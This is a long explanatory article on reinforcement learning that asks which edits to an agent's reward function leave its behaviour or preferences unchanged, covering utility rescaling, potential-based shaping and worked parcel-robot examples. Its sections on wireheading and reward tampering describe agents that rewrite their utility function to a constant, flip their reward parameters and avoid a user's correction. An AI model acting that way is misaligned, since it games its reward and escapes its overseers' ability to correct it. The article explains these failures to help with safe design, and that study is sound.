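# Which Changes to Its Own Reward Function Should an Agent Be Indifferent To?

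## What does it mean to be indifferent to a change in one's reward function?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, an agent (a program or a robot) learns by trial and error which actions bring it high numerical scores, called rewards. The reward function is the rule that assigns a reward to each step, which consists of the situation the agent was in, the action it took and the situation that followed. In most systems this rule is software, so people can change it. In principle, an agent with access to its own code can change it too. A reward edit is any replacement of one reward function by another, whoever makes it.

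Some edits to an agent's reward function change what the agent does, while others change only the numbers. Suppose someone is about to edit the code that computes the rewards of a parcel-delivery robot. One possible edit triples every reward, and another makes the code return 1 whatever happens. Either edit changes almost every reward the robot will receive. Yet tripling the rewards leaves the robot with exactly the same reasons to deliver parcels, while the constant reward leaves it with none. Explaining this difference requires some standard vocabulary and some care with the word "indifferent", which can mean at least three things here.

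### States, rewards and returns

The usual model of an agent's situation is the Markov decision process, described in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018). At each time step, the agent is in a state s, which must include everything about the past that still makes a difference to the future. The agent picks an action a, and the environment moves it to a next state s′ and gives it a reward R(s, a, s′). Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state for each state and action.

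The agent aims for a high return, which is the discounted sum of rewards along a whole course of events:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts for 10 if it comes immediately, 9 if it comes one step later and 8.1 after two steps. A reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10.

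A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Because outcomes can depend on chance, we compare policies by their expected return, which is the average return over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. An optimal policy has the highest expected return.

Three more quantities do most of the work in the theorems, and Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, define them compactly. The value V(s) is the expected return from state s onwards. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy after that:

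Q(s, a) = expected value of [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

The advantage of action a in state s is A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). All three quantities depend on the agent's policy, and the plain symbols V, Q and A stand for their values under an optimal policy. The best action in a state then has an advantage of 0, and any worse action has a negative advantage.

This explains the parcel robot. Tripling every reward triples every return, so the policy with the highest return before the edit still has the highest return after it. With a constant reward of 1 and a task that never ends, every policy has a return of 10 at γ = 0.9, so every policy is optimal. If the task can end, the robot collects 1 for each step that the task continues, so its best policy is to put off the ending, even if the ending is a successful delivery.

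### A small worked example

A task with two decisions can illustrate the definitions. The robot begins at Start, where it can choose "short", which ends the task with a reward of 4, or "long", which takes it to Midway with a reward of 0. At Midway it can choose "deliver", which ends the task with a reward of 10, or "return", which takes it back to Start with a reward of 0. The task is deterministic, and γ = 0.9.

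The actions "short" and "deliver" both end the task, so their values are just their immediate rewards, Q(Start, short) = 4 and Q(Midway, deliver) = 10.

The other two depend on what the robot does next, and because the robot can go round in a loop there is a risk of arguing in a circle. The way out is to notice that both positive rewards end the task. A run can therefore contain only one of them, and no run from anywhere can have a return above 10. Delivering from Midway gets 10 immediately, so nothing beats it, and V(Midway) = 10. It follows that

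Q(Start, long) = 0 + 0.9 × V(Midway) = 0.9 × 10 = 9.

At Start, then, "long" at 9 beats "short" at 4, which makes V(Start) = 9. Going back from Midway gives

Q(Midway, return) = 0 + 0.9 × V(Start) = 0.9 × 9 = 8.1.

This last figure is simply the reward of 10 after two steps of delay: the robot walks back, sets out again and delivers.

| State | Action | Reward | Leads to | Q | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
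| Start | short | 4 | end of task | 4 | −5 |
| Start | long | 0 | Midway | 9 | 0 |
| Midway | deliver | 10 | end of task | 10 | 0 |
| Midway | return | 0 | Start | 8.1 | −1.9 |

The optimal policy is to take "long" and then "deliver". From Start, the delivery is worth 10γ, where γ is the discount factor, so "long" is better than "short" only when γ is above 0.4.

If the robot always picks the same action in the same state, it has four possible policies. Measured from Start, "long" with "deliver" has a return of 9. "Short" has a return of 4 whichever action the policy prescribes at Midway, since the robot never gets there. "Long" with "return" has a return of 0, because the robot shuttles between Start and Midway forever.

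### Three meanings of indifference

Calling an agent indifferent to a reward edit may mean only that the edit does not change what the agent does. This is indifference in behaviour, and it depends on the two reward functions and the environment, not on whether the agent knows about the edit. Skalse and colleagues make this idea exact by choosing something that can be computed from a reward function, such as the set of optimal policies. Two reward functions are equivalent for that purpose if the result is the same for both. An edit that leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged is called policy-invariant, and there is a body of theorems on which edits qualify.

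An edit to the robot's rewards might keep "long" with "deliver" as the best policy while reversing the order of the policies below it. That edit is policy-invariant, even though it does not preserve the whole ranking of policies. The change in ranking makes no practical difference to an agent that reliably finds the optimal policy, but it can matter for an agent that has to settle for a worse one.

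A different claim, which we can call indifference in preference, is that the agent would have no preference about whether the edit went ahead if it knew beforehand that the edit was possible. "Preference" here means only that the agent calculates a higher expected return for one future than for the other, and need not imply feelings. Whether the agent has a preference depends both on the reward functions and on how it scores the future in which the edit has happened.

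*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) gives an example that closely matches the constant-reward edit. An agent plays chess through a text interface and receives rewards between 0 and 1 for legal moves and wins. Because of a bug in the interface, the agent can type a certain command instead of a move and replace its utility function, the rule by which it scores outcomes, with one that always returns 1. If the agent scores each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment, it will make the edit, since 1 is the highest possible score. If it scores the future by its current function, it will decline, because an agent that scores 1 for any move will go on to win fewer games. Two equally capable agents can therefore make opposite decisions about the same edit. Everitt and colleagues call the first agent hedonistic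 and the second realistic. They also describe an ignorant agent, which overlooks the edit's effect on its own later moves and so is indifferent to whether it makes the edit.

An agent may behave the same way before and after a change to its reward function without being indifferent to the change. Tripling the parcel robot's rewards would not alter its deliveries, but a robot that judged future outcomes by the reward function it would have then would still count the edit as a gain.

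The remaining meaning is indifference by design, in which the designers arrange for the agent to have no stake in whether an edit happens, even one that will change its behaviour. They might want this if they expect to find mistakes in the reward function and want to correct them without the agent resisting. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) describes one such agent. It scores plans by its current reward function, and it chooses each action as though it will use that function to choose all its later actions too. Future edits don't enter the calculation, so under certain assumptions the agent has nothing to gain by causing or preventing one. Its behaviour still changes when an edit happens. The calculation is close to that of the ignorant agent, except that here the designers have left out future edits on purpose.

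These meanings are easy to confuse in an argument, so it is important to keep them apart. An agent might bother to make an edit that would not change what it does. It might also refuse to let us make such an edit, or one that it would not bother to make itself.

### Implemented, observed and intended reward

So far "the reward" has meant one thing, which is reasonable in the textbook model. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* places the computation of reward outside the agent, even when it physically takes place inside the agent's body, because the reward defines the task and so must be beyond the agent's power to change at will. But this boundary is a convention, and it need not hold in the physical world. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) points out that some physical system has to compute the reward, and that system is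 a part of the world that can change.

When an agent's reward function can change, we need three terms to discuss it. The implemented reward function is the one that is running, typically as a program on a nearby computer. The observed reward is the number the agent receives from it. The intended reward function is the one that would reward the task the designers had in mind.

Everitt and colleagues show all three in a toy world where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. The designers want diamonds in the goal area and no rocks, so the intended reward at each step is the number of diamonds there minus the number of rocks. The implemented function multiplies each count by a parameter. The parameters sit on two tiles, and when the agent steps on a tile, it flips that tile's parameter between −1 and +1. The parameters start out wrong, so the implemented function rewards rocks instead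 of diamonds. If the agent passes a tile that represents the user, both parameters change to their intended values.

An agent that maximises observed reward will set both parameters to +1 and bring every diamond and rock it can find into the goal area. With one diamond and two rocks there, the observed reward is 3 per step, while the intended reward is 1 − 2 = −1, and the agent receives only the observed reward.

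### Wireheading and reward tampering

The usual word for this sort of thing, "wireheading", comes from the science-fiction writer Larry Niven, who wrote a 1969 novella about people with wires in the pleasure centres of their brains. The idea goes back to experiments on rats. In the 1950s the psychologist James Olds, then at McGill University, put an electrode into a rat's brain and missed the spot he was aiming for. According to Olds's own account, quoted in Thompson's *James Olds* (1999), the rat kept going back to the corner of the box where it had received the current. Olds and Milner published the discovery in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (1954). Given a lever that switched on the current, a rat pressed it about once every five seconds. When the experimenter cut the power, it pressed about seven more times and went to sleep.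 A rat that had not eaten for 24 hours stopped at the point in a maze where it received the current and never went on to the food beyond. In a separate experiment, described in Olds's *Pleasure Centers in the Brain*, rats had 45 minutes a day to eat. Once they could stimulate their brains during that time, they almost stopped eating, and would have starved if the experimenter had not stepped in.

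The rat experiments bear on only part of the question, because the experimenters, not the rats, decided to implant the electrodes. The experiments show what an animal does once it has a shortcut to reward, but not whether an animal that understood the operation in advance would choose to have it.

In its broad sense, wireheading means getting high reward by manipulating how reward is produced or measured instead of doing the task. Usage varies, even between papers by Everitt and colleagues. In their 2016 paper, they reserved the word for an agent that subverts the evidence or reward coming in from its environment, which excludes the chess agent that rewrites its own utility function. In their 2019 paper, they applied it to an agent that gains reward by influencing the reward function.

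Reward tampering, the more exact term, means inappropriate influence by the agent on the process that produces its reward. In the 2021 paper, Everitt and colleagues divide it by whether the agent interferes with the reward function itself or with the information fed into it. The grid agent interferes with the function when it flips the parameters. A self-driving car would interfere with the information if it found a bug in its GPS receiver that made it appear to have arrived, and used the bug to stop driving. The definition excludes an agent that only exploits a badly written rule. A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces might capture them even when this loses the game, but it would be doing what the implemented function rewards, without interfering with the function or its inputs.

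In this definition, what counts as "inappropriate" depends on the designers' assumptions. They expect the implemented reward function to match the intended one under certain conditions, and an agent tampers by breaking those conditions. In the rocks-and-diamonds world, one condition is that the agent does not dodge the user. An agent that walks round the user's tile to avoid a correction is therefore tampering with its reward function, although it has not changed any parameters. To recognize this as tampering, one has to know which part of the world serves as the reward function and which conditions the designers assumed, as well as the states, transitions and rewards.

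## Why can a utility function be rescaled and shifted but not changed in other ways?

Tripling the parcel robot's rewards left its behaviour unchanged. Other edits with this property are easier to identify if we start with a simpler agent that makes one choice and gets one outcome. Decision theory, the study of the reasoning behind choices, has a theorem about this agent's utility function, which scores outcomes much as a reward function scores steps.

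Suppose a delivery can fail, arrive late or arrive promptly, and the robot's utilities for these outcomes are 0, 4 and 10. If the robot always knows which outcome each option will bring, only the order of the numbers matters, so changing them to 0, 1 and 1,000 would not change its choices. But robots rarely know exactly what will happen, and when outcomes are uncertain, the relative distances between the numbers matter too.

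### The axioms and the theorem

In decision theory, a lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. In their 1940s book *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out the conditions an agent's preferences between lotteries must meet for it to count as maximising expected utility, the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) lists four such conditions, or axioms.

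Completeness requires that, given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or finds them equally good. Transitivity requires that if the agent finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then it finds C at least as good as A.

Continuity requires that if B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. Many people object to this requirement because it implies that they would accept a small enough risk of death for $10. The encyclopedia notes that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, which already carries a small risk of death.

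Suppose the agent finds lottery B at least as good as lottery A. Now we toss a coin. On heads the agent gets a third lottery, C, regardless of its choice, and on tails it gets whichever of A and B it chose. Independence requires that the agent still find choosing B at least as good as choosing A, whatever C is.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences meet all four conditions exactly when some utility function u exists such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected u. Other functions will do the same job, but each of them has the form

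v = a·u + b, with a greater than 0.

Rescaling and shifting a utility function means multiplying it by a positive number a and adding a constant b, which is called a positive affine transformation. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit has the same form, with a = 1.8 and b = 32.

### Why no other change will do

Rescaling a utility function by a positive constant and shifting it by any constant leaves its ranking of lotteries unchanged. If v = a·u + b with a > 0, then the expected v of any lottery is a times its expected u, plus b. The lottery with the higher expected u therefore also has the higher expected v.

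The harder half is to show that nothing else works. Suppose u and v both represent the same agent's preferences. Let W be the worst outcome and B the best, and assume the agent prefers B to W, since otherwise it would be indifferent between all outcomes. Now take any outcome X. By continuity, there is a probability p at which the agent finds a sure X exactly as good as a lottery with a chance p of B and a chance 1 − p of W. Equally good options must have equal expected utility, so

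u(X) = p·u(B) + (1 − p)·u(W)

and, for the same reason,

v(X) = p·v(B) + (1 − p)·v(W).

The probability p is the same in both equations, because it comes from the agent's preferences and not from the numbers we use to represent them. The first equation gives

p = [u(X) − u(W)] / [u(B) − u(W)].

Putting this into the second equation gives v(X) = a·u(X) + b, where

a = [v(B) − v(W)] / [u(B) − u(W)] and b = v(W) − a·u(W).

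Neither a nor b depends on X, so the same two numbers work for every outcome. And a is positive because B has a higher number than W in both functions, which completes the proof.

So we can freely choose the numbers for the best and worst outcomes, and the agent's preferences then fix all the others. In the encyclopedia's example, a traveller likes Amsterdam least and Cardiff most, and finds Bangkok exactly as good as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If we assign 0 to Amsterdam and 1 to Cardiff, Bangkok has to be 3/4, and if we assign them 1 and 5, Bangkok has to be 4.

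### What goes wrong when an edit keeps only the order

The robot with utilities 0, 4 and 10 can take the main road, which guarantees a late delivery, or a shortcut with an even chance of a prompt delivery or a failed one. The shortcut has an expected utility of 5 and the road has 4, so the robot takes the shortcut. The table shows what happens under several edits.

| Edit | Failed | Late (main road) | Prompt | Expected utility of shortcut | Robot's choice |
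|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4 | 10 | 5 | shortcut |
| Double and add 3 | 3 | 11 | 23 | 13 | shortcut |
| Take square roots | 0 | 2 | 3.16 | 1.58 | main road |
| Multiply by 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | either |
| Multiply by −1 | 0 | −4 | −10 | −5 | main road |

Taking square roots keeps the three outcomes in the same order but changes the decision, because it changes the probability p from the proof. Originally, the robot finds a sure late delivery as good as a 0.4 chance of a prompt one (with failure otherwise). After the edit, that chance must be about 0.63 to match the late delivery. The robot will therefore change its mind about any shortcut whose chance of success lies between those two figures. It decides as before about shortcuts outside that range, so someone who tested the edit on only a few gambles might conclude that it was harmless.

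Delay can have the same effect even when no chance is involved. In the small task from the previous section, waiting one step for 10 was better than taking 4 at once when γ was above 0.4. If we replace the rewards by their square roots, γ has to be above about 0.63, so the robot still waits with γ = 0.9 but no longer does with γ = 0.5. Adding rewards can also reverse a preference. Without discounting, two rewards of 4 are worth less than one of 10, but their square roots add up to 4, which is more than the square root of 10, about 3.16. An edit that preserves only the order is safe if the agent just picks the best of several sure outcomes, but it may not be safe once the agent has to weigh one outcome against chances, delays or quantities of another.

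This matters when learning a reward function from human judgements. In one common method, a person picks the better of two examples of behaviour. If the person always picks the one with the higher return, the answers show only the order of the returns. Skalse and colleagues point out that this is not enough information in environments that involve chance.

A person who makes mistakes can provide more information than one who never does. Suppose the chance of picking the better example is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the difference between the two returns. The person is then right about 73% of the time when the difference is 1, and about 99.8% of the time when it is 6. With enough repeated comparisons, we can work out the distances between the returns from the error rates. Skalse and colleagues stress that this depends heavily on mistakes following that exact pattern and on having unlimited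 data, so relying on it in practice would be unwise.

### Multiplying by zero or by a negative number

The theorem requires a positive multiplier, and the last two rows of the table show why. Multiplying by 0 gives every outcome the same utility, so the robot has no reason to prefer one option over another. Rescaling cannot restore the old preferences, because the edit erased the differences between outcomes.

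A negative multiplier keeps those differences but reverses every preference, including those between lotteries. In the table, the robot only switches from the shortcut to the road, but if it could throw the parcel away, it would, because failure now has the highest utility. A robot that maximises expected utility therefore behaves the same when its utilities are multiplied by a million, but a misplaced minus sign makes it aim for the worst outcome it can find.

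### When the scale does matter

Even a positive multiplier can change the decision if the utility is only one part of what the agent maximises. Suppose the robot maximises its utility minus a penalty for battery use. The fast route delivers promptly, with a utility of 10 and a penalty of 7, for a total of 3. The slow route delivers late, with a utility of 4 and no penalty, for a total of 4, so the robot takes the slow route. If the utilities are doubled but the penalty stays the same, the fast route totals 20 − 7 = 13 and the slow route totals 8, so the robot takes the fast route. Any multiplier above 7/6 changes the choice.

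Doubling the cost as well would have kept the choice the same. The choice depends on the relative weight of the two terms, and scaling only one of them changes that weight. Adding a constant to the utilities still doesn't affect the choice, because it raises both totals equally. The same is true when the other term is a second objective, or a penalty that some training methods add to keep a policy random or close to an earlier one.

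It also applies when the other term is somebody else's utility. Suppose two travellers both have the preferences about Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff described above, and we have one trip to Cardiff and one to Bangkok to give them. With utilities of 1 and 3/4, the total is 1.75 whoever gets Cardiff. If we multiply the first traveller's utilities by ten, the total is 10.75 if that traveller gets Cardiff but only 8.5 if the other one does. Yet the multiplication changes none of the choices the first traveller makes alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that two people can have identical preferences even if Cardiff is a dream come true for one and only the least bad option for the other. Choices between lotteries don't give us a common unit for different people's utilities, so anyone who adds those utilities has to get the unit from somewhere else.

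If utility is capped, even adding a constant can change the robot's choice. Suppose its software treats any utility above 12 as 12. The cap has no effect on the original numbers. If we double them first, they become 0, 8 and 12, so the shortcut is worth 6 and the robot chooses the road, worth 8. If we add 5 instead, they become 5, 9 and 12, and the robot again chooses the road, because the shortcut is worth 8.5 and the road 9.

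### An objection to independence

Much of the criticism of the four axioms concerns independence. The French economist Maurice Allais published the best-known example in 1953. In the encyclopedia's version, someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets, and you make two separate choices between prizes.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, risky | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
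| First choice, safe | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| Second choice, risky | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| Second choice, safer | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people take the safe option in the first choice and the risky one in the second. No utility function can account for both choices. We are free to set the utility of $0 at 0. The first choice then implies that 0.34·u($2,400) is greater than 0.33·u($2,500), and the second implies that it is smaller. Yet the choices don't look foolish. *On The Independence Axiom*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, defends them as rational because the risky option means giving up a certainty only in the first choice.

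One reply is that we have described the outcomes badly. Getting nothing after turning down a sure $2,400 may be worse than just getting nothing, and if we count it as a different outcome, the conflict with independence disappears. But redescribing outcomes in this way can make almost any pattern of choices fit the axioms, which would leave them with very little content.

A stronger reply is a money-pump argument, in which someone with these preferences faces the choices in stages. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) describes such arguments as showing that an agent would pay for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance what choices it would face.

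Suppose you first learn whether the ticket is above 34. If it is, you get the prize in the last column. If it isn't, you choose between a sure $2,400 and a 33-in-34 chance of $2,500. If you consider only what is still possible, you will make the same choice whichever prize the last column contained. Say you would take the sure money. When the last column contains $0, you would have preferred beforehand to take the gamble, but you can foresee that you won't follow through. You would therefore pay a small fee to commit yourself to the gamble, although sticking to the plan would have cost nothing. If you would take the gamble instead, the same problem arises when the last column contains $2,400.

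The essay's answer is to stick to the plan, even when a different choice looks better later. Philosophers call this resolute choice. It avoids the fee, but it sometimes means acting against what you prefer at the time. The encyclopedia questions whether that makes sense, since if keeping to a plan matters to you, it should already be part of your preferences. Gustafsson also rejects the resolute approach. Independence is therefore hard to give up for an agent that decides afresh at each stage, but the argument doesn't settle whether a rational agent has to decide that way. Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, continues to defend a rival theory that gives extra weight to risk.

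The question about reward edits doesn't depend on this dispute. A standard reinforcement learning agent ranks its options by expected return because its designers gave it that objective, whether or not rationality requires it. The uniqueness proof therefore applies to the agent, with the return from a whole course of events in place of the utility. But adding a constant to the reward at every step can change the agent's ranking, because the constant counts more times in a longer course of events.

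## Which edits leave the best behaviour unchanged in every environment?

The theorem on utility applies to an agent's returns, but designers usually edit the rewards for single steps. Two edits that look similar step by step can affect the returns very differently. A bonus for reaching Midway might lead the parcel robot to go there again and again. If leaving Midway carries a penalty that exactly cancels the bonus, the robot gains nothing from the repeated visits. Additions that cancel in this way are the only ones that leave the best behaviour unchanged in every environment, whatever the original rewards were.

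### A bicycle that rode in circles

An agent rewarded only for finishing a long task may wander for a long time before it receives anything, so designers often add smaller rewards for progress. Researchers call this reward shaping, a term from animal training. *Shaping* (Parr, 2024) gives the example of a dog that is learning to fetch slippers and at first gets a treat just for going into the closet.

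The best-known failure comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, in which Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first, the agent earned a reward whenever it headed towards the goal and received no penalty for heading away. They reported that it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point (quoted in Klassen, 2016, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*). The agent earned rewards on the part of each circle that took it towards the goal and lost nothing on the rest.

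Klassen simplifies the bicycle problem to a short row of positions with a goal at one end. Each move has a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. Adding 3 for every move towards the goal raises the reward for a step forward to 2, while a step back still gives −1. The bicycle gains 1 each time it goes forward and back, and without discounting it can eventually collect far more than 100 by repeating this.

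The parcel robot can fall into the same trap. Suppose we add 4.5 to the reward for going from Start to Midway, hoping to encourage deliveries. If the robot goes to Midway and delivers, its return is now 4.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 13.5. If it shuttles between Start and Midway forever, it collects 4.5 on every second step, for a return of

4.5 × (1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + …) = 4.5/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 23.7.

So the robot never delivers the parcel. A bonus below about 2.1 would have been harmless, but that limit depends on the reward for delivery, the length of the loop and the discount factor. In a large task, finding the limit could be as hard as solving the task.

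### The theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a type of bonus that needs no such calculation. Give each state s any number Φ(s), its potential, and change the reward to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

At each step the agent receives the discounted potential of the state it enters and pays the potential of the state it leaves. This is potential-based shaping. The theorem has two halves:

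- Shaping leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, whatever the potentials, the transition probabilities and the original rewards.
- For any addition that does not have this form, there are some transition probabilities and original rewards for which it changes the optimal policy.

The γ in the formula must be the agent's own discount factor. The potential must be a fixed function of the state alone. If the task can go on forever, the potentials must also be bounded. With no discounting (γ = 1), the theorem also requires that the task eventually end under every policy.

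Suppose we give Midway a potential of 5 and give Start and the end of the task a potential of 0.

| State | Action | Old reward | New reward | Old Q | New Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | short | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Start | long | 0 | 4.5 | 9 | 9 |
| Midway | deliver | 10 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Midway | return | 0 | −5 | 8.1 | 3.1 |

The robot still gets 4.5 for going to Midway, as with the plain bonus, but it now loses 5 when it leaves Midway, whether it delivers or turns back. The penalty comes one step after the bonus, so from Start it counts for 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and cancels the bonus. Shuttling between Start and Midway has a return of 0, as it did originally, and the robot delivers.

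Parr mentions that people sometimes leave out the discount factor and add Φ(s′) − Φ(s). With a potential of 5 at Midway, the robot still delivers. With a potential of 30, it gains 30 on arrival and loses 30 a step later, which is discounted to 27. Each round trip is worth 3, so shuttling forever has a return of 15.8, compared with 12 for delivering.

### Two proofs that shaping is safe

The first proof adds up everything that shaping contributes along a course of events through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

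[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does γ²Φ(s₂). After T steps, only the two ends of the sum remain:

γᵀΦ(sₜ) − Φ(s₀), where sₜ is the state after T steps.

If the task never ends and the potentials are bounded, the first of these terms shrinks to 0 as T grows, so the new return is G′ = G − Φ(s₀). The agent's policy doesn't affect its starting state, so shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same.

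Loops can earn some shaping reward, as Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose Midway has a potential of −5 and the robot begins there. It gains 5 by going to Start and loses 4.5 by returning a step later, a net gain of 0.95 after discounting. If the robot loops forever, these gains add up to 5. But it also gets 5 extra for delivering immediately, so it has no reason to loop.

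The second proof goes state by state. It uses the Bellman equation, which relates the value of an action to the values of the actions that can follow it. For an agent that acts optimally, the equation is

Q(s, a) = expected value of [R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q(s′, a′)],

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. Now subtract Φ(s) from both sides, and inside the brackets add γΦ(s′) and take it away again:

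Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = expected value of [R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))].

The first three terms in the brackets are the edited reward. The quantity Q − Φ therefore satisfies the Bellman equation of the edited task. With γ below 1 that equation has only one bounded solution, so

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s) and V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s).

Every action in a state loses the same amount of value, so the best action stays the best. In the table, both values at Midway fall by 5, and turning back remains 1.9 worse than delivering. Klassen notes that the same identities hold for every policy, not just an optimal one. A policy that fell short of the best return by 1 before the edit still falls short by 1 afterwards. Shaping therefore preserves the ranking of policies and leaves every advantage unchanged.

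### Why no other addition is safe everywhere

To argue for the second half of the theorem, we compare two courses of events, A and B, that start from the same state. Let F be the amount the edit adds to the reward at each step, and suppose that F adds up to D more along A than along B. We can then choose original rewards that make B better than A by D/2. The agent prefers B before the edit, but afterwards A is better by D/2, so the agent switches to A.

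It remains to show that such a pair exists whenever F is not shaping. Pick a state z where the agent could stay forever, and let K(s) be what F adds up to if the agent goes straight from s to z and stays there. Suppose a detour through another state x never made any difference to this total. Then for every s and x,

F(s, x) + γK(x) = K(s), so F(s, x) = K(s) − γK(x).

But this is shaping with the potential Φ = −K. So if F is not shaping, some detour must change the total, and an environment where the agent can choose between the direct way and the detour gives us A and B. If F also depends on the action, it may have different values for two actions that lead to the same state, and a choice between those two actions gives us A and B too.

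Whether the plain bonus of 4.5 at Midway does harm depends on the environment. Suppose we block the way back to Start, so the robot can no longer loop. With a reward of 10 for delivery, the bonus is harmless, because "long" was already the better choice. With a reward of only 2, "long" is worth 1.8 without the bonus and the robot should choose "short", which is worth 4. The bonus raises "long" to 6.3, so the robot chooses "long" instead. The theorem implies that we can't rule out harm from a plain bonus without knowing something about the task, not that the bonus will do harm in any particular task.

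Doubling every reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged, even though it amounts to adding R to itself and R is usually not a shaping term. It is safe because the added rewards match the original ones. Adding the same numbers to some other reward function could change the optimal policy. Ng and colleagues therefore list multiplication by a positive number separately, as the change already familiar from utility theory.

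Knowing that some transitions are impossible often doesn't allow any more edits. For example, the designer of a robot that moves on a grid may not know where the walls are, but does know that the robot can't jump from one corner to the other. In *Calculus on MDPs*, Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) assume that we know only that some transitions are impossible. They also require that wherever two different next states are possible, different actions could lead to them, so that the agent might be able to choose between them. They show that under these conditions, shaping with bounded potentials is still the only addition that preserves the optimal policies for all original rewards.

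Jenner and colleagues also give a way to check for shaping without having to guess the potential. Take two routes of two steps each that leave the same state s and arrive at the same state t, one through x and the other through y. A shaping term must add the same amount along both:

F(s, x) + γF(x, t) = F(s, y) + γF(y, t).

The addition is shaping only if this holds for every pair of routes. That is also sufficient if any two steps from the same state can reach a common state with one more step each.

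### Constants added to every step

In a task that never ends, adding a constant c to every reward is a special case of shaping. Give every state the potential Φ = −c/(1 − γ). Then

γΦ − Φ = −(1 − γ)Φ = c.

With γ = 0.9, adding 1 to every reward is the same as giving every state a potential of −10, and it raises every policy's return by 10.

The parcel robot's task can end, after which the robot no longer receives the constant. If we add 1 to every step, delivering from Midway is worth 11 and shuttling forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so the robot still delivers. If we add 2, delivering is worth 12 and shuttling is worth 20, so the robot shuttles instead. In general, if we add c to every step, shuttling is worth more when 10c is greater than 10 + c, or when c is above 10/9 (about 1.11).

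A large enough negative constant makes the robot switch to the short option. Adding −6 to the reward at every step gives "short" a return of −2, while "long" followed by "deliver" has a return of −6 + 0.9 × 4 = −2.4.

We can make the constant harmless again by making up for the reward the robot misses when it finishes. With c = 2, a robot that shuttles forever collects 20 in total, so we add 20 to the step that ends the task and 2 to every other step. "Short" is then worth 24, "long" followed by "deliver" is worth 2 + 0.9 × 30 = 29, and shuttling is worth 20. These are the original returns of 4, 9 and 0 with 20 added to each.

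Sometimes designers want the constant to affect behaviour. *CycleRL* (2026) describes a bicycle controller that receives a constant reward for every time step the bicycle stays up. A fall ends the run and stops the reward, so the agent has a reason to balance. But the constant could also encourage the agent to stand still, so the designers gave more weight to the rewards for keeping to the right speed and direction.

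### Why the potential must be zero at the end

Ending a task also causes a problem for shaping. The first proof relied on the leftover term γᵀΦ(sₜ) shrinking to 0, but the term remains if a run stops after a few steps. Its size depends on when and where the run stops, and the agent can influence both.

Suppose the end of the robot's task has a potential of 60, and Start and Midway have potentials of 0. Any action that ends the task now earns an extra 0.9 × 60 = 54. "Short" is worth 58 and "deliver" is worth 64, but the robot has to wait a step before it can deliver, so "long" is worth only 0.9 × 64 = 57.6 and the robot chooses "short". If the end has a potential of −12 instead, the robot avoids ending the task, because delivering is worth 10 − 10.8 = −0.8 and shuttling forever returns 0.

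Neither case contradicts the theorem. If the robot stayed in the end state forever and shaping continued there, it would lose 60 − 54 = 6 reward at every step, for a discounted total of 60, cancelling everything it had gained. In practice, the software ends the run before these losses occur.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two endings. One has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the other has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. With shaping, the agent prefers the ending with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99. An earlier fix was to switch off shaping for the last step, but this only moves the problem to the states just before the end, where the potentials can differ in the same way.

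Grześ's solution is to set the potential to 0 wherever a run stops, including when the software cuts it off after a fixed number of steps, which may happen in any state. The same state can keep its usual potential in runs that pass through it without stopping. Without discounting, if the task always ends, the final potential need not be 0, but it must be the same at every ending.

### How shaping fits with utility theory

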